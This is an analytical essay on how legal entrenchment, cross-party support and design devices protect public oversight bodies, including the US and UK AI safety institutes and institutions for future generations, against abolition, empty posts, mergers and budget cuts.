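# Legal entrenchment and public support as protection for AI oversight bodies against abolition

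## The bodies in question and the ways they end

An oversight body is a public body that investigates, evaluates, advises on or regulates the conduct of government departments or private companies. Examples include audit offices, ombudsmen, climate councils and consumer agencies. Since 2023 governments have added bodies that deal with advanced artificial intelligence, and some of these have already changed their name, leadership or purpose.

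In the United States, for example, the Department of Commerce founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, which now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in office (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, became acting director. In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the centre still existed, but according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

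People who work on how to protect bodies like this usually point to a firm legal basis, public and cross-party support, or a record of good work. The AI bodies are too new to show what protects them, so most of the evidence has to come from older bodies, above all from institutions for future generations, which are public bodies that represent the interests of people not yet born in present decisions. The political scientist Michael Rose searched the world's liberal democracies for such institutions and found 25, the earliest from 1993 (*Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, 2024). Nine of them no longer existed by 2022, having lasted nine years on average.

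### What the bodies do

An evaluator tests or measures something and reports the result, as CAISSI does with new AI systems. A regulator can bind people through rules, licences or fines. An ombudsman takes complaints from citizens, investigates them and recommends a remedy. Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations in its first 18 months, according to *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026). The authorities and firms concerned had 30 days to answer its recommendations. A commissioner is typically one appointed person, with a small staff, who promotes a cause across government and monitors how well others pursue it. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales does this for 56 public bodies and some local councils.

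Titles are a poor guide to a body's role, though. Hungary's ombudsman was formally a parliamentary commissioner, while the European Union's Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness is a member of the executive, the branch an oversight body would normally watch.

A body's powers are more informative than its title. Rose uses "hard power" for a power that others cannot ignore, such as a right to sue, a delaying veto, or a duty on others to reply in writing and justify any refusal. Only four of the 25 bodies ever had one. Most could publish, advise and recommend, but governments could ignore advice they disliked. Rose uses "guardian" for an institution for future generations run by independent experts rather than serving politicians. Guardians are closest to what people usually mean when they call for independent AI oversight, and they have ended more often than the other types: five of nine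 had closed by 2022, although successors replaced two of those.

### Why they are exposed

Laws in democracies are biased towards people alive now, which Thompson's *Representing future generations* calls presentism. Rose's *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (2024), following the political scientist Michael MacKenzie, identifies four sources of this bias: voters discount the future, politicians need something to show before the next election, interest groups with money at stake now lobby for their immediate interests, and the people who will live with the results have no vote or voice. A guardian who does the job properly faces all four at once, because the job consists largely of telling ministers that something their voters want will harm people who do not exist yet.

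Timing makes this worse, because a new body may face two elections before its effect can be measured. For *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven people who work on or study such bodies. One said the Welsh commissioner's effect took eight years or more to become measurable, while electoral terms run from three to five years.

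The burdens of having such a body, meanwhile, begin immediately, though they can be small. Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations had at most four staff and a yearly budget of about €400,000, yet money was still one of the reasons for closing the office. Delays to legislation probably mattered more than the money, since a commissioner who comments on bills slows down the people who write them.

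Strong bodies of this kind have proved harder to keep than to create. Israel and Hungary created the two most powerful offices on Rose's list, both in economically difficult years, and the Hungarian parliament did so almost unanimously. These cases are evidence against the conclusion, drawn by some philosophers, that a society that neglects the future would never create an office with real power to defend it. Rose calls this the bootstrap objection, after the philosopher Michael Kates.

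How far this applies to AI is debatable. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because many people who benefit from AI testing are alive and can vote. But voters can't see the harms that testing prevents, while the burden of testing falls on identifiable firms with lobbyists and on governments that want the growth those firms promise.

### Six ways to end or weaken a body

Abolition ends a body's existence as a separate organisation. Weakening leaves the body in existence but takes away money, powers, independence or part of its mandate. Governments have six main ways to do either.

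1. Repeal: the legislature strikes out the rule that created the body, as in Israel in 2010.
2. Leaving the post empty: nobody appoints a successor, as in France, where the Council for the Rights of Future Generations stopped working in 1995 while its founding text stayed in force.
3. Merger into a larger office: Hungary put its ombudsman under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.
4. Cutting money: a new British government ended the funding of the UK Sustainable Development Commission, which closed in 2011.
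5. Replacing the leadership or changing the mandate: the new reporting line from CAISSI to the White House belongs here, since it changes who directs the work.
6. Never setting the body up: the Balearic Islands passed a law that provides for a commission, and in mid-2026 there was still no commission.

One of these endings can follow another. Israel's repeal abolished an office that had been empty for about four years, so anyone who looks only for repeals will misdate its end and miss the more important decision to leave it empty. Budget cuts are hard to classify because a partial cut weakens a body, while a total cut closes it. A cut can also backfire. The members of Malta's Guardian of Future Generations resigned over their tight budget, and the government then gave the body more money and staff.

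Sources differ on how to count mergers. Rose treats the Hungarian ombudsman as having ended in 2011 and its successor, a deputy commissioner, as a new institution from 2012. The atlas by Rose and Hoffmann lists one office that has existed since 2008 and later lost its independence. Both descriptions are fair, but merger counts as abolition here because the separate organisation ends.

The six also differ in how much a government has to do. Repeal requires a vote, and a merger usually does too, which means a debate on a set date and a chance for opponents to take part. A government can leave a post empty or a body unopened by doing nothing.

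### What the law can fix in place

A body's legal basis is the kind of rule that creates it. Rose ranks four levels. The lowest is an executive decision with no law behind it, which a minister or president announces and a successor can undo the same way. The second is secondary law, a decree or regulation that a government issues under existing powers and can replace with another. The third is a statute, which needs a vote of the legislature to change. The highest is a constitutional provision, which usually needs a supermajority to change or faces some other hurdle that an ordinary bill does not. Of Rose's 25 bodies, two had a place in a constitution (both in Hungary), eight more rested on a statute, and the other fifteen had secondary law or no law behind them.

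Each step up the scale raises the number of people who must agree before the rule can change. How much protection this adds depends on who holds the votes. A government with a reliable parliamentary majority can change a statute with little more than some delay and publicity. Israel's commissioner could in effect hold up a bill for as long as he needed to assess it, but he understood that a simple majority could amend the law behind his office, and he used the power sparingly.

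Legal entrenchment, a broader idea than legal basis, covers any legal rule that makes it harder to abolish or weaken a body than to make an ordinary government decision. Two such rules are easy to confuse with legal basis.

One is removal protection, a rule that the head of a body may be dismissed only for stated causes. The Welsh commissioner has a loose form of it, since ministers may dismiss a commissioner who is unfit for the office, or unable or unwilling to do the job. Hungary had a related procedural rule that required two-thirds of parliament to agree to any dismissal. Removal protection covers the current officeholder but does not ensure that the post is filled. In Israel, the commissioner's five-year term ended without a dismissal, and the post stayed vacant, contrary to the law.

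The other protection is guaranteed funding. A body can have a statute and a well-protected head and still depend every year on the government it criticises for its funding, as the Welsh office does. Hungary's ombudsman had a separate line in the state budget, which made cuts harder to hide, though parliament still voted on it.

The table gives the main cases in order of founding.

| Body | Dates | Legal basis | Fate |
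|---|---|---|---|
| France: Council for the Rights of Future Generations | 1993–1995 | Secondary law | Seats left empty |
| Canada: Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development | since 1995 | Statute | Continues inside a larger agency |
| United Kingdom: Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Secondary law | Closed after the government ended its funding |
| Israel: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2006; repeal in 2010 | Statute | Post left empty, then repeal |
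| Hungary: Ombudsman for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Constitution | Merger into a larger office |
| Hungary: Deputy Commissioner for Future Generations | since 2012 | Constitution | Continues under a superior |
| Malta: Guardian of Future Generations | since 2012 | Statute | Continues |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | since 2016 (law of 2015) | Statute | Continues |
| Balearic Islands: Commission for the Well-being of Future Generations | law of 2023 | Regional statute | Not set up by mid-2026 |
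| United States: CAISSI | since 2023 | Executive decision | Continues with a new name and new reporting line |

The American centre had no statute of its own in June 2026, but that could change. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that month to put the centre into law.

Ten cases is a small sample, and they do not fit the scale neatly. Both bodies based on secondary law ceased to exist, but so did one based on a statute and one included in the constitution.

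### Which protection against which threat

Public support, the main rival to law as an explanation of why bodies survive, means citizens' approval of a body, whether or not they would act on it. Approval seems easy to get. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a six-country survey in which more than 75 per cent of respondents favoured institutions for future generations. Whether those people would notice a closure depends on salience, which is how much an issue affects what voters and politicians do. It also depends on whether the body has an organised constituency, meaning groups that know it, benefit from it and can mobilise when somebody attacks it. Cross-party support is backing from parties that are likely to alternate in government, and a body can have it even if most citizens have never heard of that body.

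Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to the powers it uses. In *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, Smith looks at Israel, Hungary and Wales and argues that public participation can raise legitimacy.

The people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed named cross-party support more consistently than any other protection, and several also stressed a clear legal mandate. Seven interviews with people in the field are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can only weakly test them, particularly when "protection" could mean protection against any of six different threats. A rule that stops a body's repeal may do nothing to keep its posts filled, and voters who would defend it against closure may never hear that its reporting line has moved. For each case, the question is therefore which protection works against which way of ending.

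Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. A body may last because it bothers nobody. Hungary's deputy commissioner survived, but the office lost almost half of its instruments in the merger and can use the rest only with a superior's agreement. The Israeli office lasted five years, but 93 of its legislative initiatives succeeded in that time. CAISSI is still open, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

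## The argument for legal entrenchment

The usual case for writing an oversight body into law starts with a change of government. New ministers dislike the body, try to close it, and find that they cannot do so alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Sooner or later a government will want to end the body.
2. Legal hurdles raise the number of people who must agree before it can.
3. Some of those people will refuse.
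4. Officials will obey the hurdle.

Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus (2021) take this argument furthest in *The need for durable institutions for future generations*. They point out that an institution has to exist before it can achieve anything, and they consider even a body that only offers foresight unsafe unless the constitution protects it. When Rose scores these bodies for strength, he makes the milder assumption that a body with a higher legal basis should withstand political pressure better.

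### How well the premises hold

So many guardians have closed that a deliberate attempt to abolish an oversight body is likely enough to plan for. But a government may also let a body lapse because it doesn't care enough to keep it going. To prevent that, the law has to require the government to act by a deadline and give somebody the power to enforce that duty.

Legal hurdles almost by definition raise the number of people who must agree to a change, but the size of the increase varies a lot, even between rules of the same legal rank. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), notes that an American statute is harder to change than a British one, since both houses of Congress and normally the president must agree. Knowing that a body has a statute therefore tells us little about its safety unless we also know who votes on statutes in that country. A supermajority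 rule that stops a hostile government from cutting a body's powers will also stop a friendly one from adding to them.

The premise most likely to fail is that somebody will refuse. Requiring extra votes protects a body only if people with different interests hold those votes, and a second chamber controlled by the same party adds little beyond some delay. High hurdles do stop some changes. *Cases of Failed Amendments*, a chapter in Tsebelis's *Changing the Rules* (2025), attributes failed constitutional amendments in Italy and Chile primarily to rigid amendment rules. But those amendments concerned how the whole state should work. An opposition party might well trade away a small office that most of its voters have never heard of, even if it would never trade away the electoral system.

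### What a government with 52 per cent of the seats can do

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats in its main chamber, and a government hostile to the AI oversight body holds 52 of them. The government obeys the law. It appoints the body's head, who serves a fixed term, and it can pass a budget through the main chamber alone. No rule sets a deadline for opening the body's office or filling the post of head.

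The table compares four legal bases. Where there is a second chamber, the opposition controls it and can use it to veto any bill except the budget. The two-thirds clause applies in a country with a single chamber. It guarantees that the body exists as a separate office, but an ordinary statute sets the body's powers and mandate.

| The government wants to | Executive decision | Statute | Statute and hostile second chamber | Two-thirds constitutional clause |
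|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the founding rule | Can, at once | Can, by bill | Cannot | Cannot |
| Leave the post empty | Can | Can | Can | Can |
| Merge the body into another | Can, at once | Can, by bill | Cannot | Cannot |
| Cut its money | Can | Can, in the budget | Can, in the budget | Can, in the budget |
| Replace the head | Can, at once | Can, by bill or at the end of the term | Only at the end of the term | Can, by bill or at the end of the term |
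| Change the mandate | Can, at once | Can, by bill | Cannot | Can, by bill |
| Never open the body | Can | Can | Can | Can |

To abolish a body set up by statute, the government must pass a bill. If it expects to win the vote 52 to 48, three of its own members can defeat the bill by changing sides. This protection is modest, but it helps when the governing party is divided or some of its members support the body.

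The hostile second chamber can block repeal and merger outright if it has a real veto. The British House of Lords can only delay most bills for about a year, so it could postpone repeal or merger but not prevent it. Under the two-thirds clause, the government needs 67 votes and must find 15 of them among its opponents. If it wins two-thirds of the seats by itself, as one alliance did in Hungary in 2010, it can meet the threshold without opposition votes.

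The second chamber protects the mandate better than the constitution does. If a constitutional clause guarantees only that the body exists, 52 members can still change its mandate. None of the arrangements in the table stops a government from leaving a post empty, cutting the budget or never opening the office, so a government that wants to avoid a public fight will probably do one of these.

### Devices against each way of ending

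Designers can also choose protections other than the legal rank of the founding rule. In the next table, "yes" means the government needs consent from outside its own majority to make the move. "Partly" means the device delays or limits the move or exposes it to challenge, and a dash means the device has little or no effect.

| Device | Repeal | Empty post | Merger | Budget cut | New leaders or mandate | Never set up |
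|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | – | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Removal protection | – | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Staggered multi-member board | – | Partly | – | – | Partly | – |
| Earmarked funds | – | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Supermajority for repeal | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | – |
| Constitutional clause | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | – |
| Referendum before abolition | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
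| Treaty or supranational law | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Fixed terms should be combined with protection against removal, as American commissions have long done. Without that protection, members can be dismissed before their terms end, and if the terms are short, the protection soon expires. Even with both safeguards, seats become vacant on known dates.

A staggered board spreads that risk. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a new government needs up to three years to appoint a majority. It can also leave the vacant seats empty, and after three years only two members remain, which may be too few to make a valid decision.

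Earmarked funding, such as a levy on the firms an oversight body supervises, takes the body out of the yearly budget round, but parliament can still redirect the levy by an ordinary vote. A rule requiring a supermajority for repeal works only where a higher law makes it binding, and many countries have no such law.

A treaty is the only device with an entry in every column, because it gives outsiders a right to complain. The European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to set up an authority that EU law requires, whichever party governs. But the process is slow, the government is usually still free to choose a weak design, and a state can leave the treaty.

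None of the eight devices fully solves the problem of the empty post, although it is easy to solve. A holdover rule keeps the outgoing head in office until a successor arrives. A default rule passes the appointment to someone else, such as the speaker of parliament or a panel of judges, when ministers miss a deadline. Either rule would have helped more in Israel than a higher legal basis.

### Why officials obey

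This argument assumes that politicians obey the law, which needs explaining. Hobbes thought that no law could bind a sovereign, since whoever can repeal a law can escape it. James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, worried that rights on paper would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Levinson notes that courts don't solve this problem, because a government with money and soldiers still needs a reason to obey judges.

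Levinson collects several reasons from social science why institutions last. People with opposed interests gain from a settled way to resolve disputes, even one they would not have picked, because fighting over the rules takes time and resources. Parties that expect to alternate in power may leave each other's courts, central banks and agencies alone. Lobbyists, firms and officials put effort into learning how to work with an institution and would lose the benefit of that effort if the institution were abolished. Some arrangements benefit groups that then defend them, as American homeowners and lenders have defended tax relief on mortgage interest. After enough time, people also stop thinking of an arrangement as a choice.

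Most of these reasons are weak for a small, new oversight body. Nobody has built a career around it yet, and the people it benefits most may not have been born. Finland's Committee for the Future is in a better position. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) describes a parliamentary committee that has operated since 1993, with 17 members drawn from all parties in proportion to their seats. A party that loses an election still has places on the committee, so every party has something to lose if the committee closes. The committee also has little formal power, which Jones and colleagues count among the reasons for its survival.

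A constitutional clause can make up for some of this weakness because the same amendment rule protects the rest of the constitution. Levinson argues that decision-making institutions last longer than single policies partly because they decide many issues, so those who lose on one expect to win on another. A government that breaks the amendment rule to get rid of a troublesome commissioner damages a rule it relies on for much else, so it may respect the clause even if it doesn't care about the commissioner.

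In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats enforcing limits on officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect a limit when doing so is in their own interest, which depends on whether enough citizens would react together to a breach. Citizens find this hard because they want different things and disagree about what counts as a breach, and because a ruler can wrong one group while keeping another content. A clear written rule helps by giving everyone the same signal that a breach has occurred.

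If Weingast is right, the wording of an entrenchment clause matters a great deal. If the clause is "Parliament shall elect a commissioner within 90 days of a vacancy", any journalist can report a breach on day 91. No breach of "The state shall ensure adequate representation of future generations" would ever be that clear. People also have to care about the breach, however, and an unfilled post in a small agency is unlikely to make anyone protest.

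In a reply to Levinson, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz argues that officials obey out of self-interest, but also because they feel a moral obligation to accept what the community has decided. He traces the idea to Aristotle and finds it among the American founders. Such an obligation would help small bodies, since a sense of duty doesn't depend on the size of the office. The idea is difficult to test, though, because dutiful and cautious governments behave alike until they can break the rule with little consequence.

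Obedience to constitutions also often breaks down over long periods. Sonia Mittal and Weingast, in work summarised by PolicyEd, cite findings that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. When a constitution fails, its entrenched clauses fail with it. Levinson himself concludes that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make something hard to change in practice. When the defeated Federalist Party packed the American courts in 1801, Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law behind the plan, began to impeach Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission.

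### Clumsy by design

Fear of successors has a drawback that the four premises leave out. The political scientist Terry Moe examined it in a 1989 chapter on American agencies. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, summarises the chapter with page references. An interest group that succeeds in creating an agency knows that it may lose the next election, so it protects the agency with a design it would never choose on technical grounds. It writes detailed rules that leave little discretion, limits the number of political appointees, resists oversight by politicians and routes decisions through court-like procedures.

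The losing side usually helps design the agency too, and it wants the agency to fail. It asks for rights to appeal and delay, and for ways for politicians to intervene later. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." His examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Labour unions, unsure of the future, added awkward mechanisms to force it to act, and business groups secured a fragmented structure in return for compromising.

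Moe also argued that the choices made when an agency is created normally last longer and matter more than later ones. A strongly entrenched body may therefore keep, for decades, both the rules its founders wrote to protect it and the rules its opponents added to weaken it. One test for any proposed safeguard is whether the founders would still want it if they knew they would stay in power.

In his later *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe objects that theorists treat institutions as cooperation that benefits everyone, when winners impose many of them on losers. His objection also qualifies the reassuring accounts of why losers obey. A firm that never wanted an oversight body has no stake in keeping it, and if the firm obeys because it lacks the power to change the rule, it will keep looking for a chance to change it.

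### Entrenchment by referendum

Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus want to address a guardian's legal weakness and doubtful legitimacy together. Critics complain that a guardian has no democratic right to limit what living people may choose. If voters themselves put the guardian into the constitution, that complaint becomes much weaker and repeal becomes harder.

They argue that a campaign could win such a referendum by changing what citizens expect of the future and by appealing to civic patriotism, meaning pride in a country's shared institutions rather than in ethnicity. The campaign would link past decisions, present problems and future prospects in one story.

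Australia tried something similar for a different group in October 2023, when it voted on whether to write into the constitution an Indigenous Voice, a body that would advise parliament and government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Protection against abolition was an explicit part of the case for the Voice. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons explained in *Referendum on a Voice ensuring it passes* that no government could then abolish the body without another referendum. About 60 per cent of voters rejected the proposal.

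One referendum cannot settle the matter, and the debate about the Voice involved race and history in ways that a debate about a guardian for future generations would not. But the Voice had living beneficiaries who could campaign for it, while future generations cannot campaign for a guardian. Defeat can also make it harder for a government that might have created the same body by statute, because it has to explain why it is going ahead after voters refused. The claim that only the constitution can make a body safe is too strong, since Canada, Malta and Wales have all kept bodies that rest on ordinary statutes.

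### Objections

The strongest forms of legal entrenchment are not available in some countries. In *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, Tremmel (2017) notes that in countries without a written constitution, such as the United Kingdom and Israel, an ordinary act can in principle change constitutional provisions. A British law that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal could probably still be repealed by a simple majority, because Parliament cannot bind its successors.

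The objection is correct about formal law, but Levinson points out that legislatures can constrain their successors in many other ways. A subsidy that creates a powerful lobby can be harder to undo than a supermajority requirement. Even a rule that a later parliament may lawfully repeal can make it politically harder to attack the institution it protects. The Scotland Act 2016 declares that the Scottish Parliament is not to be abolished unless the Scottish people vote for it. Westminster could repeal that section at any time, but it would have to do so publicly.

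**Entrenchment overrides later voters.** This is the more serious objection in principle. Levinson concedes that when a people appears to bind itself, a temporary majority may really be extending its power over others. The objection is particularly awkward for an institution for future generations, because entrenching it will eventually restrict the choices of the people it claims to represent.

The force of the objection depends on the body's powers. A guardian that only publishes and advises takes no decisions away from voters, so protecting its existence asks little of them beyond tolerating criticism. But if a regulator can forbid products or fine firms, a two-thirds rule for abolishing it would let 34 members of a 100-seat chamber keep a policy that most voters reject. Defenders of independent agencies reply that elected governments also depart from what the median voter wants, in alternating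 directions, and that a moderately independent agency can even out the swings. That supports some insulation, but hardly a supermajority requirement for abolition. A reasonable compromise would be to require a supermajority for the first ten or fifteen years, while the body builds a record, and a simple majority after that.

**Entrenchment locks in a bad design.** AI changes quickly, so the founders of an oversight body will get things wrong. Nobody in 2023 could have listed the tests that an evaluator of AI systems would need in 2026, and a constitutional clause prescribing a list written in 2023 would now be an obstacle.

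The standard reply, which supporters of the Voice gave, is to entrench the body's existence and leave the details to ordinary law. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Referendum Australia's gateway moment* argued that a constitution should never fix detail, and that permanence in principle would let the Voice change without fear of abolition. But a majority can use this flexibility to ruin a body as well as to repair it. In the example above, the 52 members could rewrite the constitutional body's mandate even though they could not abolish it.

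Jaag's (2026) economic model of charitable foundations, in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, helps show when guaranteeing an organisation's survival is worth this risk. The model starts with a single well-meaning decision-maker who both invests in the organisation and later decides whether to close it. For this decision-maker, keeping the option to close is always at least as good as promising never to use it.

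The answer can change when somebody else does the early work. In the model, a manager chooses an amount of effort *e*, which reduces the manager's payoff by *ce*²/2 and adds *αηe* to it if the foundation survives. Here *η* is the productivity of effort, *α* is the manager's share of the benefit and *c* sets how fast the reduction grows with effort. The manager's best choice of effort is *αη/c* if survival is guaranteed and *pαη/c* if the foundation survives only with probability *p*, so an 80 per cent chance of survival brings 80 per cent of the effort. A guarantee is worthwhile when the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the loss from keeping the foundation open in bad conditions.

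The same reasoning plausibly applies to the staff of a testing agency, who have little reason to spend years on new methods if they expect the next government to close it. In Jaag's model, later decision-makers are never hostile to the foundation's purpose, so the model leaves out the main reason for entrenching a public body. It does include the opposite danger, that managers will keep a useless organisation alive for their own sake, and Jaag recommends a fixed end date to address this. For a public body, an end date with an option to renew would force a regular review of the design, but it would also let a hostile government close the body by not renewing it.

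## Bodies created by executive decision, including the American and British AI institutes

A government needs no legislative vote to end or weaken a body created by executive decision. Within a year of a change of leadership, France and Britain each lost a body that represented long-term interests. The AI institutes in Washington and London have just as little legal protection, but both still exist after a change of government.

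### Two bodies that closed

President François Mitterrand created France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations by decree in 1993, with the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau as its chair. In 1995 the next president, Jacques Chirac, resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific. Cousteau resigned in protest and nobody replaced him. Chirac never formally abolished the council, so he never had to give a reason for ending it. The dispute over the tests seems the most likely reason, although Chirac had little incentive to revive a rival's advisory council anyway.

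Tony Blair's government set up the UK Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 to advise ministers, and later asked it to check how well departments kept their environmental promises. It had about 60 staff when a Conservative-led coalition took office in May 2010. Two months later the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that its funding would end. The government said it needed to save money and that departments should take responsibility for sustainable development themselves.

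Critics suspected that ministers simply wanted to be rid of a body that marked their work. The saving was only a few million pounds a year, which fits that suspicion. But the coalition closed or merged scores of public bodies in the same period, including many that had never embarrassed anyone, so the commission may just have been easy to cut. (Welsh ministers, who had also used the commission, went on to look for a replacement that would be harder to close.)

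The commission lasted a decade under the party that founded it but less than a year under the next government, which shows the risk of judging a body's durability before power changes hands.

### The American institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress had no part in the decision, though in 2024 it set aside up to $10 million for the institute. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let her staff test new models before release. According to the publications list of NIST, its parent agency, the institute's early work included testing a model before release jointly with the British institute, drafting guidelines for developers and helping to bring together an international network of similar institutes in San Francisco.

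Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived the order's revocation because the department had created it by a separate decision, but Kelly left in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it more work, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to help deliver the plan.

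The new priorities are plain from slides that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026. They list five focus areas for the centre:

- adoption of AI across the American economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

The centre could still test models for dangerous abilities under these aims, and it did. But a newcomer could not have learned from the list that the centre began as a safety institute.

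In April 2026, the department's first choice for director was Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns lost the job after four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which is that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it picked someone else. The difference between the accounts has no legal importance, because the director had no removal protection and the department didn't need a reason.

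It picked Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described his departure in July as abrupt. MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman of NIST filled in for him.

Meanwhile, in June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

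Politicians from both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that good public research helps American developers of models and benchmarks. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, presented this as a way to keep America's competitive edge. In August, Khanna complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, linked that gap to the centre's lack of a director. Both men appealed to competition with China, and neither put much emphasis on the public's interest in knowing whether American models are safe, which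 was the original reason for having the institute.

The pause was narrower than some press reports suggest. NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The list also includes a joint project with the British institute and guidance, issued under the centre's newest name, on handling incidents during training and testing. The pause may mainly have affected reviews of American models before their release, but the government has not explained the pause's limits.

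The executive order behind the pause also gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not mention the centre and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

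Zhang (张), a journalist writing for a Chinese financial news site, describes in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* two more important episodes that largely bypassed the centre. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and lifted it once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. The centre played no major part, even though it belonged to the same department. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and did not include the centre among the agencies it named.

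*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that in September 2026 Trump told all departments to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. By mid-October the centre had its third name, CAISSI. The rule applied across the government, so the name is not evidence of a new purpose. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who had said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights.

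Changes in who directs the centre matter much more. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* covered a new White House structure for AI policy in October. The plan to move three senior officials out of the centre became public the same month. Reuters added that about six months earlier, around the time Burns left, Lutnick had asked two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three officials being moved would report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

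By November the staff also reported informally to the White House, and critics told ABC News that the centre might now soften or hide findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right, because officials close to the president have more influence but are less free to contradict him.

The table sums up the three periods.

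| | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly until February 2025 | In 2026: Collin Burns for days, Chris Fall for three months, then Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Main tasks | Safety tests, guidelines, international network | Security tests, Chinese models, adoption of American AI | The same, with closer White House direction |
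| Public work | Joint test with Britain, draft guidelines | Assessments of Chinese models, measurement guides; pause in model reviews from June 2026 | Guides on incidents and on testing for misuse |

The centre's budget hardly changed through all of this, so it reflects almost none of what happened there. ABC News reports a budget of $10 million a year, the same as the 2024 ceiling, although there are now more models to test and they are far more capable. That sum can pay for a few dozen specialists at most.

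The American institute still has broad tasks in late 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for AI abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign AI systems. It is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which is an unusual job for an oversight body.

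### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the British AI Safety Institute by ministerial decision in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding and became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A minister can therefore reorganise it like any other team in the department.

Labour kept the British AI Safety Institute after winning the election of July 2024. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. Both governments apparently found "safety" harder to defend than "security", although they disagreed about a good deal of AI policy.

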